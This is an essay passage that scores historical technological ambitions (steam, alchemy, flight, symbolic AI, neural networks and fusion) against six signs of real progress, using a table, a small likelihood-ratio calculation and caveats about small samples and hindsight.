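The table applies the six signs to each case at a date when the outcome was still uncertain. The results depend on which goal is chosen, so the table uses the ambitious one in each case: cheap power for industry in general (steam), gold from base metals, controlled flight with an engine and a pilot, a machine with general human abilities (both kinds of AI), and affordable fusion electricity.

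| Case and date | Useful products | Required quantity improving | Specific problems identified | Easy part leads to hard part | Constraint weakening | No known law against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1760 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Alchemy, 1600 | By-products only | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Flight, 1900 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Symbolic AI, 1965 | No | Unclear | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
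| Symbolic AI, 1985 | For narrow uses | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neural networks, 1995 | For narrow uses | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion, 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Steam scores surprisingly badly. In 1760 engineers were building larger and cheaper engines, but nobody was systematically measuring how much coal they wasted, and Watt had not yet explained why they wasted it. Ironworkers were making better cylinders, so the "No" under "Constraint weakening" could arguably be "Partly". The row would also look much better if the goal were to pump water out of mines, which the engine had been doing for almost fifty years.

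For alchemy, the doubtful entry is the one about specific problems. Alchemists had detailed questions about purifying mercury or regulating a furnace, but answering them would have brought them closer to making gold only if their theory of metals was right, so a chemist who believed the theory would have written "Yes".

Flight gets "Partly" for continuity because by 1900 gliders had carried people and engines had driven unmanned models, but nobody had combined the two. Newcomb would have written "No", since he thought each increase in size made the problem harder. He might also have objected to the last column, although his scaling law set no fixed limit on size.

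The 1965 entries for symbolic AI are the most disputed. Papert would have said that programs were improving, that researchers had identified the right problems and that faster computers would remove the main constraint. Dreyfus would have denied all three, and each man was partly right. With Papert's answers, the row for symbolic AI in 1965 would be almost the same as the row for flight in 1900.

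By 1985, researchers knew that they lacked a way to give programs common sense, and logicians had made some progress on reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. But expert systems did not become more general as they grew, and even Lenat, who believed in the symbolic approach, had said so.

Computers were getting cheaper for everyone in 1995, but this counts in favour of neural networks and not of Cyc because Cortes and colleagues had measured what networks gained from more data, and using more data required more computing power. Their result covered only narrow tasks, and a sceptic could fairly have written "Partly" under both "Required quantity improving" and "Constraint weakening". Symbolic AI had no comparable measurement showing that a larger program would get closer to general intelligence.

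Fusion gets "Partly" for its required quantity because the triple product of tokamaks has stalled while the energy gain of laser experiments has risen. Stronger magnets are easing one constraint, the size and cost of a machine that can confine the plasma, but tritium breeding and the survival of the walls remain untested. The National Ignition Facility has already met the narrower goal of producing more fusion energy than a machine delivers to its fuel.

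### Which signs separate the successes from the failures

The last column is the same for all six cases, so it doesn't show which were making real progress, though it can rule out some other projects. Useful products don't show this either, because flight had none in 1900 and symbolic AI had some in 1985. A good list of specific problems doesn't show it either, because steam lacked one and symbolic AI eventually had one.

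The two most useful signs are improvement in a required quantity and a weakening constraint. Flight and neural networks had both, while alchemy and the symbolic AI of 1985 had neither. The signs are more convincing when someone has measured the connection between them. Chanute could calculate how much weight an engine of a given power would support, so a lighter engine brought flight closer by a known amount, whereas nobody could calculate how much closer to general intelligence another million rules would bring Cyc. But steam succeeded even though in 1760 it had only weak improvement and no clearly weakening constraint. A strict rule based on these two signs would have rejected it then, five years before Watt thought of the condenser.

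Continuity helps a little in identifying real progress. Only alchemy and symbolic AI in 1985 have a clear "No", but the successes have only "Partly" and "Unclear", which would not have given an observer much confidence.

Six cases are far too few to turn this into a reliable rule, and only five of them have an outcome. If a coin toss decided whether each of the five settled projects showed a sign, that sign would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five outcomes. With six such signs, the chance that at least one matches all five is about 17%.

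A rough likelihood ratio shows how much depends on a single judgment. Of the three successes, two had both of the useful signs, and neither of the two failures did. With samples this small, a common correction is to add one imaginary case with the signs and one without to each group:

successes: (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

failures: (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.25

The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 71%. If Papert's answers for 1965 count, one of the two failures also had both signs. The 0.25 then becomes 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability rises only to about 55%.

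The cases are also famous, so anyone who fills in the table today knows how they ended. A weakening constraint in 1900 is easy to find if you know that the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A fairer test would take a long list of projects, including forgotten ones, from an old source such as Gartner's charts from the 1990s, and ask people to judge them from documents of the time without knowing the outcomes.
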